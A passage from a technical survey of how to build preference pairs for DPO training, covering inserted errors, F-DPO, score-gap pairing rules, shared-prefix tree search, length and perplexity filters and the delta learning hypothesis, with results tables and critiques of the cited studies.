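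These edits can still leave a response correct. Replacing "Bruges" with the close but different value "Brugge" would keep the sentence true, because Brugge is the city's Dutch name. The paraphrasing prompt has no instruction to write anything false, so the model may only reword the sentence. A developer could run the entailment check from the previous section on each altered copy and keep only the copies that fail it.

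### Results from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Lakara and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 0.5B with different kinds of rejected summaries to find out which errors help. GPT-4o scored the results by splitting each summary into single statements and calculating the share that the source supports.

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None inserted | 0.73 |
| False entities | 0.71 |
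| False entities and heavy paraphrasing | 0.71 |
| False entities and light paraphrasing | 0.77 |
| False entities with both light and heavy paraphrasing | 0.74 |

False entities alone did not help, and neither did adding heavy paraphrasing, but adding light paraphrasing gave the best score. Lakara and colleagues conclude that DPO is sensitive to how much the rejected summary differs from the original, because when the difference is large, the model may learn the style of the chosen summaries instead of their faithfulness.

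They then compared DPO with SFT on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. For all but the largest, they also tried three rejected summaries per chosen one, with increasing amounts of paraphrasing. They used two versions of the loss for this. One averages the log-ratios of the three rejected summaries, and the other uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two responses.

| Student | Before training | SFT | DPO, one rejected | Three rejected, averaged | Three rejected, Plackett-Luce |
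|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | – | – |

DPO beat SFT by 0.04 for the smallest model and 0.02 for the next, and the two tied for the larger models. A nearly empty summary can still be faithful, so the researchers averaged faithfulness with a completeness score. On this measure, DPO led SFT by 0.03 for the 0.5B model, 0.02 for the 1.5B and 0.01 for the 7B, and the two tied for the 3B.

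These leads are small compared with the noise. In a fuller version of the results, the 0.5B model scores 0.74 before training, 0.75 after SFT and 0.77 after DPO, with a standard deviation of 0.04 on the DPO score. The scoring is also imprecise. On summaries that people had already checked, GPT-4o gave an average of 0.81 to those with hallucinations and 0.97 to clean ones. The researchers also used the faithfulness score to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep, so part of the gain may come from selecting for GPT-4o's judgments.

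Training with one rejected summary worked at least as well as training with three at every model size tested. Treating the three as separate pairs didn't help the 0.5B model, which scored 0.74, either. Lakara and colleagues conclude that "less is more", but the extra summaries were more heavily paraphrased, and heavy paraphrasing had already lowered the score with ordinary DPO. Three lightly altered summaries might have done better.

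### F-DPO: factuality labels and a larger margin

Inserted errors can also supplement a dataset of ordinary preference pairs. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* does this with F-DPO. F-DPO starts from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 pairs labelled by people and models. GPT-4o-mini labels each response $h = 0$ if it is factual and $h = 1$ if it is hallucinated. Under the prompt used, vague or incomplete answers also count as hallucinated.

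A language model then rewrites some of the correct answers so that they contain two or three subtle factual errors but still sound confident. The final dataset has 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, the chosen response is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated. Both responses are factual in 15,000 pairs and hallucinated in the other 10,000.

Besides swapping the responses in pairs where only the chosen one is hallucinated, F-DPO changes the loss:

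$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{F\text{-}DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r) - \lambda\,\Delta h]\big), \qquad \Delta h = h_r - h_c$$

After the swap, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected response is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss when $\Delta h$ is 0. When $\Delta h$ is 1, the chosen response's log-ratio has to exceed the rejected one's by $\lambda$ before the loss falls to 0.693, the value at which ordinary DPO starts.

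The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100. With a beta of 0.1, a pair with $\Delta h = 1$ would start with a weight of almost 1 instead of 0.5. At a margin of 5, where ordinary DPO has almost stopped learning, the weight under F-DPO would still be 0.993, so the model keeps learning from these pairs for much longer. This may also explain why values of $\lambda$ between 50 and 100 gave similar results, since the weight can't go above 1.

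The researchers trained seven models and had GPT-4o-mini score their answers for factuality from 0 to 10. An answer that scored below 5 counted as hallucinated. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers on held-out Skywork prompts and on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts.

| Model | Skywork: before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
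| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

On the Skywork prompts, ordinary DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more. With F-DPO, all seven hallucinated less than with ordinary DPO, and all except Gemma 2 2B hallucinated less than before training. Qwen3 8B improved most, with its hallucination rate falling from 42.4% to 8.4%.

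Very little of this carried over to AlpacaEval, where Qwen3 8B hallucinated slightly more after training and most of the other models changed by about a point or less. Most had little room to improve, but a model that hallucinates on 42% of one set of prompts and 2% of another is probably failing at something besides facts. In the paper's two printed examples, the judge gave ordinary DPO's answer a factuality score of 1 because it went along with an illegal or unethical request, and gave F-DPO a high score for refusing or urging legality. The Skywork figures therefore seem to measure safety as well as truth. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, so the models may partly have learned to give answers it scores highly, though its scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample.

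The swap and the larger margin both contributed. For Llama 3 8B, ordinary DPO gave a rate of 29.0%. The swap alone lowered it to 26.0%, the larger margin alone to 23.4%, and the two together to 15.4%. For Gemma 2 9B, the swap alone did about as well as the full method, at 6.4% against 6.8%. Every run included the inserted errors, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed.

### Checking mistakes that a model writes

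An inserted error is useful only if it looks like a mistake the student could make. When a model is prompted to write mistakes, its output may give them away, for instance with a statement that the next step will be wrong. In *LiteSearch-VL*, Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026) wrote a program to catch such cases while training Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 4 billion parameters to answer questions about pictures by searching the web in several steps.

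The chosen responses were single steps from a teacher's recorded searches. For each one, GPT-5 wrote worse alternatives of up to five kinds: answering too early, using the wrong tool, searching with a vague query, repeating an earlier search, or ignoring the image. A validator made of ordinary rules then tested five things:

- **Format.** The step follows the required structure.
- **Type of mistake.** A "wrong tool" step has to use a different tool from the teacher's, and a "vague query" step has to use the same one.
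- **Leaked answers.** The step doesn't contain the correct final answer.
- **Giveaway phrases.** The reasoning doesn't mention that it is a deliberate mistake.
- **Image references.** The step refers only to images that exist at that point in the search.

In an early audit, 54% of the sampled records had a problem. The researchers added two rules to GPT-5's prompt, to stay in character and to use only existing images, and the rate on the same sample fell to zero. The full run produced 324,121 pairs, of which about 234,000 were short enough to train on.

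The validator can check that a written-in error has the right form, but not that it is actually an error. A "vague query" that uses the teacher's tool passes even if it would find the answer just as quickly as the teacher's query. An LLM judge could compare the two queries, but this would take a lot of compute at this scale.

DPO on these pairs added little to SFT. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 28.4% to 29.4% for the 2B model and by 1.7 points to 30.8% for the 4B model. The 95% confidence intervals are about seven points wide and overlap. After DPO, the 4B model left 511 of 1,240 questions unanswered, down from 587, but its correct answers rose only from 248 to 254, while answers about the wrong subject rose from 298 to 362. Although many rejected steps showed the model answering too early, training made it answer more often, and usually wrongly.

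Khaki and colleagues call DPO a refinement of SFT. They suggest that future work use mistakes from the student's own searches, which they had avoided because running the searches during training would have used most of their budget.

### How severe and how plausible the errors should be

A slightly wrong response gives DPO a precise target, but the error may be too small to affect training. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested this by having Qwen2.5 7B rewrite the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with different amounts of error. They then trained the same model with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad, and averaged its scores over tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding, knowledge and truthfulness.

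| Errors in the rewritten responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 64.3 |
| Few | 66.4 |
| A moderate number | 67.4 |
| Many | 68.5 |
| Almost entirely wrong | 64.4 |

Adding more errors helped until the responses were almost entirely wrong, at which point the benefit disappeared. In TrueBrief, light changes worked better than heavy ones, but the heavy paraphrasing also reworded most of the summary. Both results are evidence against using rejected responses that are completely different from the chosen ones.

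Asking for specific kinds of error also helped. When the model inserted factual mistakes, faulty logic and hallucinations in equal shares, the average reached 70.2. Hallucinations alone gave 69.9, with most of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Rao and colleagues noticed that inserting hallucinations often made responses shorter, which gives the model being trained a cue, length, that is unrelated to truth.

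Plausibility can also determine the order of training examples. In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to judge whether an answer is hallucinated. The false answers came from two existing datasets, MedHallu and HaluEval, and were designed to be convincing. The results may not carry over to writing faithful answers, which is a different task.

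MiniCheck, the grounding model described in the previous section, scored how well the source text seemed to support each false answer. The researchers dropped answers that scored below 0.25 as too obvious and sorted the rest from low to high, so training began with false answers that were easy to spot and moved on to more convincing ones. The table compares this order, called a curriculum, with random selection. F1 combines the share of hallucinations that the model flags with the share of its flags that are right.

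| Model | Order | F1 on MedHallu | F1 on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Random | 52.8 | 44.6 |
| 1B | Curriculum | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| 3B | Random | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| 3B | Curriculum | 75.9 | 75.3 |

The gain for the 1B model is misleading. A model that flags every answer as hallucinated gets an F1 of 66.7 if half the answers are hallucinated, and the 1B model's accuracy was only 53% on MedHallu and 47% on HaluEval. The 3B model learned the task, with accuracies of 78% and 77%. It also beat the untrained model by 2.5 to 6.4 points on three other sets of questions.

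The most convincing errors seem to matter most. When Pandit and colleagues also removed false answers with grounding scores above 0.75, the 3B model's average F1 fell from 75.6 to 71.2. Keeping the obvious errors lowered it less, to 74.3.

### Do inserted errors resemble the student's own?

A student may never make the errors that another model inserts. Suppose the student is describing Hotel Alder and has to give the number of rooms. It assigns 89.9% probability to the correct "24", 10% to "12", which is the number of parking spaces, and 0.1% to "26". The editing model wrote "26" in the rejected response.

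If DPO makes "26" a hundred times less likely and nothing else changes much, the student still gives a wrong number 10% of the time. If the rejected response had said "12", the same reduction would have cut the error rate to about 0.2%. With a beta of 0.1, the margin is about the same in both cases (0.46 and 0.47), so you couldn't tell them apart from the training loss. In real training, other probabilities change too, because the same weights affect every number the model writes. Learning to avoid "26" might also teach the model to copy the figure listed beside "Rooms", but this would have to be tested by experiment.

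In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared inserted errors with the student's own. They sampled five solutions to each of about 9,000 mathematics problems and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. They then had the student edit single steps of the correct solution, for example by replacing a number, swapping two terms or deleting one, which changed about ten tokens per step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems).

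| Training pairs | Qwen2 7B: GSM8K | MATH | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Sampled errors | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Inserted errors | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |

Inserted errors worked about as well as sampled ones. Combining them worked best, though the combined set also had more pairs. The model seems to learn different things from the two kinds of error. GPT-4o sorted Qwen2's remaining mistakes on MATH by type. Training on sampled errors alone had not reduced wrong substitutions and missing terms, but adding inserted errors did. Misunderstandings of the problem became more common with both methods, and a model would not learn to avoid them from an arithmetic slip inserted into a correct solution.

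This comparison favours inserted errors. The student model wrote them itself, and Xu and colleagues had first studied which mistakes models make, so the edits imitated real failures. Errors are also easy to insert in mathematics, where changing almost any number in a solution makes it wrong.

The best number of inserted errors differed between the models. Qwen2 did best with one edited step per problem and got worse with more. Llama, whose solutions were about three steps longer, did best with three edited steps.

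*SeaPO* compares original pairs with error-inserted pairs outside mathematics. With ordinary DPO, UltraFeedback's original pairs raised Qwen2.5 7B's average score from 64.3 to 64.8, while pairs with inserted errors raised it to 69.4. The original rejected responses came from other models, and although some contain natural mistakes, many are good. A larger model found hallucinations in 6,515 of them, compared with 47,069 of the rewritten ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of reliable labels than for that of artificial errors.

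The same study suggests that a model other than the student can insert the errors. When Qwen2.5 7B inserted them itself, training with KTO brought it to 70.2. Errors from the 72-billion-parameter version brought it to 71.0, and errors from the 1.5-billion-parameter version to only 66.4. A very small model may be unable to insert convincing errors, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suspected.

Inserted errors can also hurt performance on tasks they don't match. The same training raised Llama 3 8B's score on one version of TruthfulQA from 36.2 to 55.0, but lowered its scores on both mathematics tests by two to three points and on a reasoning test from 68.5 to 62.9.

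Pandit and colleagues compared training a hallucination detector on designed errors with training it on a model's own wrong answers. The 3B model reached 78.2% accuracy on MedHallu when trained on designed errors and 71.7% when trained on natural ones. But MedHallu's test questions also use designed errors, so the comparison favours training on them. Neither TrueBrief nor F-DPO includes a run with only the student's own hallucinations as rejected responses, so the objection remains unresolved for summaries and factual answers.

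Before training, a developer can get some idea of whether inserted errors are good targets from the reference model's log-probabilities, which DPO requires for every rejected response. If the inserted errors are far less likely under the student than the errors it makes when sampled, they are probably poor targets.

Other methods try to make the errors more like the student's own. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), which trains models to handle unsafe requests that include images, starts with 3,000 inserted errors of five types. It fine-tunes a model on them and samples more rejected responses from that model, which brings the total to 18,654 pairs. This should make the wording more natural, but the researchers still chose the types of error. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) takes both responses from the student instead of inserting errors. It uses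 a trained classifier to estimate which one hallucinates, so the pairs again depend on a filter that makes mistakes.

*HII-DPO* changes the input instead of the response. A program repeatedly masks an object in a photograph, such as the sink in a kitchen, until a detector no longer finds it. The student then describes the altered picture ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the masked object, the picture goes into the training set, and the rejected responses come from the student's own faulty descriptions of it.

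The same method could work on text. If a program deletes the row for parking spaces from Hotel Alder's record and the student still writes that the hotel has 12 parking spaces, the number is a hallucination that this student really produces.

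## Choosing which responses to pair

Inserting an error into a good response produces one pair, but sampling many responses to a prompt produces many possible pairs. If 20 of a prompt's 64 responses pass the filter and 44 fail, there are 880 possible pairs. Using all of them would give that prompt far more weight than prompts with few pairs, so a pairing rule selects one or a few. The rule might pair the best response with the worst, require a certain gap in score, choose rejected responses that nearly passed, or match responses that start with the same text.

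### How far apart the scores should be

The most controlled evidence comes from Kim and colleagues. They used their 64 responses per prompt to build a separate dataset for each combination of scores, such as responses that met four constraints paired with responses that met one. Each dataset had the same number of pairs and prompts. They then trained a fresh copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each dataset with one pass of DPO.

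The table shows results for training prompts with four constraints. Each score is the percentage of responses that met every constraint, on IFEval and on two harder tests with four or six constraints per prompt.

| Chosen meets | Rejected meets | IFEval | Four-constraint test | Six-constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.7 | 27.8 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 79.2 | 37.5 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 77.4 | 37.7 | 13.8 |
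| 4 | 3 | 74.1 | 33.4 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 79.0 | 39.5 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 78.7 | 38.5 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 74.6 | 33.6 | 11.2 |

Rejected responses that meet almost all the constraints make poor training pairs. When the chosen response met all four constraints, the trained model scored 79.2 on IFEval if the rejected response met one constraint, but 74.1 if it met three. That drop is about two thirds of the gain from training. With five constraints per prompt, pairing responses that met all five with responses that met four raised the score to only 72.4.

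The gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores mattered much more than the chosen response's score. Pairs scored three and zero did about as well as pairs scored four and one, and pairs scored three and two did about as well as pairs scored four and three. A pipeline can therefore use hard prompts for which the student never writes a perfect response.

Widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses also brings diminishing returns. When the chosen response met three constraints, using a rejected response that met one constraint instead of two added 4.1 points on IFEval. Using a rejected response that met none added only another 0.4.

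Near misses may do badly because separately sampled responses differ in many ways unrelated to the label. Two stories about a boy lost in a shopping mall have different plots, wording and lengths, even when one is preferred only because it meets one more constraint. DPO still raises the probability of the whole preferred story and lowers that of the other. The edited mathematics solutions in the previous section were also near misses, but they worked well, probably because they differed from the correct solutions in little besides the error.

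### Responses with the same opening

One way to reduce irrelevant differences is to pair responses that begin with the same text. Suppose both start with $p$ and continue with $s_c$ and $s_r$. Log-probabilities add up token by token, so the opening contributes the same amount to both log-ratios and cancels:

$$\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r) = \big[\rho(p) + \rho(s_c \mid p)\big] - \big[\rho(p) + \rho(s_r \mid p)\big] = \rho(s_c \mid p) - \rho(s_r \mid p)$$

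Descriptions A and B of Hotel Alder both begin "Hotel Alder in Bruges has". These words don't affect the margin, which depends only on what follows, starting with "24" or "12".

Kim and colleagues produced such pairs with Monte Carlo tree search. The model writes part of a response, then branches into four different continuations. It completes each continuation four times, and the scores of the completed responses show which branches are promising. The search extends these branches to a depth of five, while still trying some it has rarely visited. Two branches from the same point then supply the chosen and rejected responses.

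The next table compares these pairs with ordinary sampled ones. The two datasets in each row are the same size, but sizes may differ between rows, so the scores are not comparable with those in the first table.

| Constraints in prompt | Chosen meets | Rejected meets | IFEval: separate openings | IFEval: shared openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
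| 4 | 4 | 3 | 76.7 | 79.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 78.1 | 78.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 75.6 | 77.4 |

Over all 16 comparisons with four or five constraints per prompt, shared openings added about half a point on average. Almost all of this came from the four near-miss comparisons, where the gap was one constraint. These gained 1.5 points on average, and the other twelve gained 0.1. This fits the explanation that near misses suffer from irrelevant differences.

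Even when the paired responses shared an opening, wider gaps worked better than near misses. When Kim and colleagues held the number of tree-search pairs fixed, pairs of four against one scored 79.5 and pairs of four against three scored 75.7. The near misses in the table probably did better because tree search finds many of them, so that dataset could be larger.

Kim and colleagues conclude that tree search is usually not worth its complexity, though it may help when quality is hard to measure. A simpler method, which they did not test, would be to cut a response off partway through and sample several new endings.

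### Mixing wide and narrow gaps

Accepting several gap sizes yields pairs for more prompts than accepting only one. Kim and colleagues tested whether this lowers the quality of training. They started with tree-search pairs in which the chosen response met four constraints and the rejected one met one, then replaced some of them with pairs that had smaller gaps, keeping the total number of pairs fixed.

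| Rejected response meets | Four-constraint prompts: IFEval | Six-constraint test | Five-constraint prompts: IFEval | Six-constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 78.9 | 14.6 |
| 1 or 2 | 79.8 | 15.2 | 78.5 | 14.4 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 80.0 | 15.9 | 78.5 | 15.3 |

Mixing raised the IFEval score by 1.5 points with four-constraint training prompts and lowered it by 0.4 with five-constraint ones. On the six-constraint test, the full mixture did slightly better in both cases. The paper's abstract says combining wide and narrow gaps "often yields the best performance", but these differences are small and each comes from a single training run. The safer conclusion is that some near misses do little harm when most pairs in the dataset have wider gaps.

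### Harder prompts

Prompts with more constraints might seem better preparation for hard tests. To find out, Kim and colleagues varied the number of constraints in the training prompts. The chosen response always missed one constraint, and the rejected response met two or three fewer than the chosen one. These are the results for sampled pairs:

| Constraints in training prompts | Chosen meets | Rejected meets | IFEval | Six-constraint test |
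|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 79.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 79.5 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 77.8 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 79.4 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 78.6 | 13.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 76.7 | 12.9 |

Training on six-constraint prompts gave the worst results, even on the six-constraint test. Kim and colleagues suggest that very hard prompts overwhelm the model.

Another possible reason is that a gap of three constraints is 75% of a four-constraint prompt but only 50% of a six-constraint one. The table allows a rough comparison at the same 50% gap. Four-constraint pairs in which the chosen response met three constraints and the rejected one met one still beat six-constraint pairs in which they met five and two, by 79.4 to 77.8 on IFEval and 14.8 to 12.3 on the harder test. Difficulty itself therefore seems to matter. However, with tree-search pairs three constraints apart, four- and six-constraint training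 prompts did equally well on the six-constraint test.

### The worst of 400 responses

Pairing the best response with the worst can give poorer results when more samples are drawn, even though the gap between the two widens. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from Llama 3 8B Instruct, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest with the lowest. After DPO, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 45.2% with five samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Before DPO, the model scored 23.8%.

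The researchers then kept the best of the 400 responses as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. They selected it by how many standard deviations (SD) its score was from the average for its prompt.

| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 |
| 2 SD below average | 49.1 |
| 1 SD below average | 48.3 |
| Average | 48.2 |
| 1 SD above average | 42.3 |
| 2 SD above average | 28.4 |

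Xiao and colleagues recommend using a response that scores two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one, and results from similar experiments on three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters mostly supported this. But rejected responses scoring anywhere between that point and the average worked nearly as well here. The rejected response mainly needs to be better than the very worst responses and clearly worse than the chosen one.

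In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. They attribute this to overfitting, and the low loss suggests that the responses in these pairs are too easy to tell apart. They also argue that a very large reward gap leaves DPO little to learn. This argument is weaker, because the DPO loss doesn't use the reward model's scores, and every pair starts with an implicit reward margin of zero.

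Their own results also suggest that the size of the score gap is not the problem. When they paired the lowest-scoring response with one 2 SD above the average, the win rate was 39.4%, lower than with the best response, even though the gap was narrower. The lowest of 400 responses may be a poor choice of rejected response, perhaps because it is garbled in a way the student's outputs rarely are, or because the reward model has misjudged it.

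For practical use, Xiao and colleagues use the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for 2 SD below average. If scores are normally distributed, it is on average only about 1.2 SD below, which is still within the range that worked well. With this rule, all four models improved as the number of samples rose from five to 100, and only Llama 3 8B Instruct got slightly worse at 200.

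The benefit of so many samples is uncertain. Another team had reported a win rate of 48.2% for the same model by pairing the best and worst of only five samples, 0.9 points below the 49.1% in the table.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kim and colleagues got their best results with rejected responses that failed most constraints, while Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest scores were harmful. Much of the conflict disappears when both use the same scale. On the four-constraint test, untrained Llama met 71.5% of the constraints, or 2.86 out of four. If the constraints are independent and equally hard, the standard deviation is

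$$\sqrt{4 \times 0.715 \times 0.285} \approx 0.90$$

A response that meets one constraint is then about 2.1 SD below the average, almost exactly the level Xiao and colleagues recommend. This is only an estimate, because the training prompts used other types of constraint.

A response that meets no constraints is about 3.2 SD below the average. Xiao and colleagues found that responses 3 SD below the average were nearly as harmful as the worst ones, but Kim and colleagues found no such harm. The scoring may explain this difference. A story can break every formatting rule and still be good and typical of what the student writes. A reward model scores the whole response, so its lowest scores are more likely to go to broken or off-topic text.

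Pairing the best response with the worst is reasonable when there are only four or five, because the lowest-scoring one is rarely extreme. With hundreds of responses and a learned score, the rule needs to limit how low the rejected response can score.

### Minimum scores and gaps

Some pipelines set a minimum quality for the chosen response as well as a minimum quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used such rules to train models that turn scanned Brazilian documents into JSON. These models sometimes repeated a phrase until they reached the output limit, and DPO was mainly meant to stop this.

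Each of 23,726 documents had five candidates, four from fine-tuned models and one reference transcription. An LLM judge scored them from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, accuracy, formatting and JSON structure, and the researchers averaged the four scores. Five candidates make ten pairs, and the gap required depended on the better response:

| Higher score in the pair | Smallest gap allowed |
|---|---|
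| Below 800 | Discard the pair |
| 800 to 899 | 400 |
| 900 or more | 200 |

Responses scoring 950 and 700 make a valid pair, but responses scoring 850 and 600 do not, although the gap is the same. A pair scoring 780 and 100 fails because neither response is good enough to imitate. The pairing rules kept 49,170 of 237,260 pairs, or 21%. The researchers set no upper limit on the gap and deliberately kept looping outputs as rejected responses.

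Five models were tested on 496 pages. The quality score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the output matches the correct text.

| Model | Looping pages: SFT | SFT, then DPO | Quality: SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Nanonets-OCR2 3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
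| olmOCR-2 7B | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.928 | 0.927 |

The paper gives two different figures for olmOCR-2. Loops became rarer in every model, though only by a few pages in the last three. Quality barely changed except in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, where it fell by 0.026. Cardoso and colleagues did not train on pairs chosen without the gap rules, so we can't tell from their results whether 200 and 400 are good thresholds.

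This success doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues, who wanted better answers in general. Cardoso and colleagues wanted to remove one particular failure that their models actually produced, and for that purpose the worst outputs, such as looping pages, are the right ones to reject.

*LLM-jp-4*, a report on a family of Japanese models by Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), describes looser rules. Their 8-billion-parameter model generated four responses to each prompt, and an LLM judge scored them from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response was paired as chosen with the lowest-scoring as rejected if the highest score was at least 7 and the two scores differed by at least 2. For safety prompts, scored from 1 to 5, the highest score had to be at least 4 and the difference at least 1.

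If several responses tied for the lowest score, the program could use two of them as rejected responses in separate pairs. Extra rejected responses may add little, as with TrueBrief's summaries. Liu and colleagues built 154,561 pairs, but they report no scores from before DPO, so their rules are an example of current practice but not evidence that it works.

### Limits on length and probability

LLM judges often give longer answers higher scores, so a gap in scores may partly reflect a difference in length. DPO can also reduce its loss just because the two responses differ in length. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The log-probability of a 400-token chosen response then falls by 4, and that of a 600-token rejected response falls by 6. With a beta of 0.1, the margin rises to 0.2 and the loss falls, although the model has learned nothing about quality.

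Liu and colleagues therefore discard a pair if one final answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. Huang and colleagues, whose pipeline appears in the first section, instead allow a difference of up to 100 words. The ratio limit is stricter than the fixed limit for short answers but looser for long ones. For example, answers of 20 and 110 words fail only the ratio limit, while answers of 400 and 590 words fail only the fixed limit.

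Neither limit suits every task. If the prompt asks for at most 50 words, the model should learn to control length from the pair. A ratio of 1.5 would also remove most of the looping pages in *DharmaOCR* and all the truncated translations that Vajda and colleagues used as rejected responses. It makes sense to apply the limit only to pairs whose label doesn't depend on length.

A filter can also use the probabilities that the student gives to the two responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, do this for a model that answers questions about images. The model writes both responses itself, and in one type of pair the rejected response comes from a version of the picture with added noise. The first test is perplexity, which for a response of $T$ tokens is

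$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

Both responses must be below a threshold, which removes text that the model finds very unlikely. A 60-token response with a log-probability of −42 has a perplexity of about 2, and garbled text has a much higher one. The second test uses the difference in log-probability under the reference model:

$$M = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

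Zhang and colleagues keep the pair only if $M$ is within a set range. Unlike the DPO margin, $M$ does not change during training. A large positive $M$ means the model already strongly favours the chosen response, and a large negative one means it strongly favours the rejected response.

In text tasks, this second test would also act as a length limit. If two responses both have a perplexity of 2 but are 60 and 120 tokens long, their log-probabilities are about −42 and −83, so $M$ is 41 or −41. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens would avoid this. Both tests need almost no extra computation, but a strict perplexity limit would also remove good responses from a teacher whose style differs from the student's.

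### When random choice is enough

A check that only returns pass or fail gives no way to rank the passing responses against each other, or the failing ones. Miao and colleagues, who used unit tests to check code, picked one passing and one failing response at random for each pair, and their models improved.

More elaborate selection may not be worth the effort in online DPO. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compared random selection with active selection, which tries to pick the most informative examples, and found little difference. Even with random selection, a reward model or LLM judge still decides which response is better. Fresh responses from the student are also varied and close to its current behaviour, so even a random sample of them is useful.

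Kim and colleagues' results on contrast could still be right. They compared datasets in which every pair had the same gap, and the worst dataset contained only near misses. Active selection chooses among pairs with different gaps, so it offers a smaller gain.

When a prompt contains several constraints, pairing a random passing response with a random failing one can produce mostly near misses, which were the weakest pairs in Kim and colleagues' experiments. For example, if a model meets each of four constraints 71.5% of the time, independently of the others, 56% of its failing responses miss only one. The program has already counted the constraints that each response meets, so it can require the two responses to differ by two or three without further checks.

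## Pairs labelled by model strength instead of by checks

A pipeline can also skip checks by code or a judge, and simply use a stronger model's response to each prompt as the chosen one and a weaker model's as the rejected one. Every prompt, however hard, then yields a pair from just two generations. But some of the labels will be wrong, and both responses in a pair may be poor.

### The delta learning hypothesis

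In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that labelling pairs by model strength can work even when both models are weaker than the student. They propose that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two responses (the delta), even if neither is better than what it already writes. If so, SFT on the chosen responses should make the student worse, or at best not help, while preference training on the pairs should make it write better responses than the chosen ones.

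One test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT but not DPO. It initially solved 76.0% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, while Llama 3.2 3B solved 75.7% and Llama 3.2 1B solved 44.4%. After DPO with the 3B model's answers as chosen and the 1B model's as rejected, the 8B model solved 81.5%. SFT on the 3B model's answers lowered the 8B model's score.

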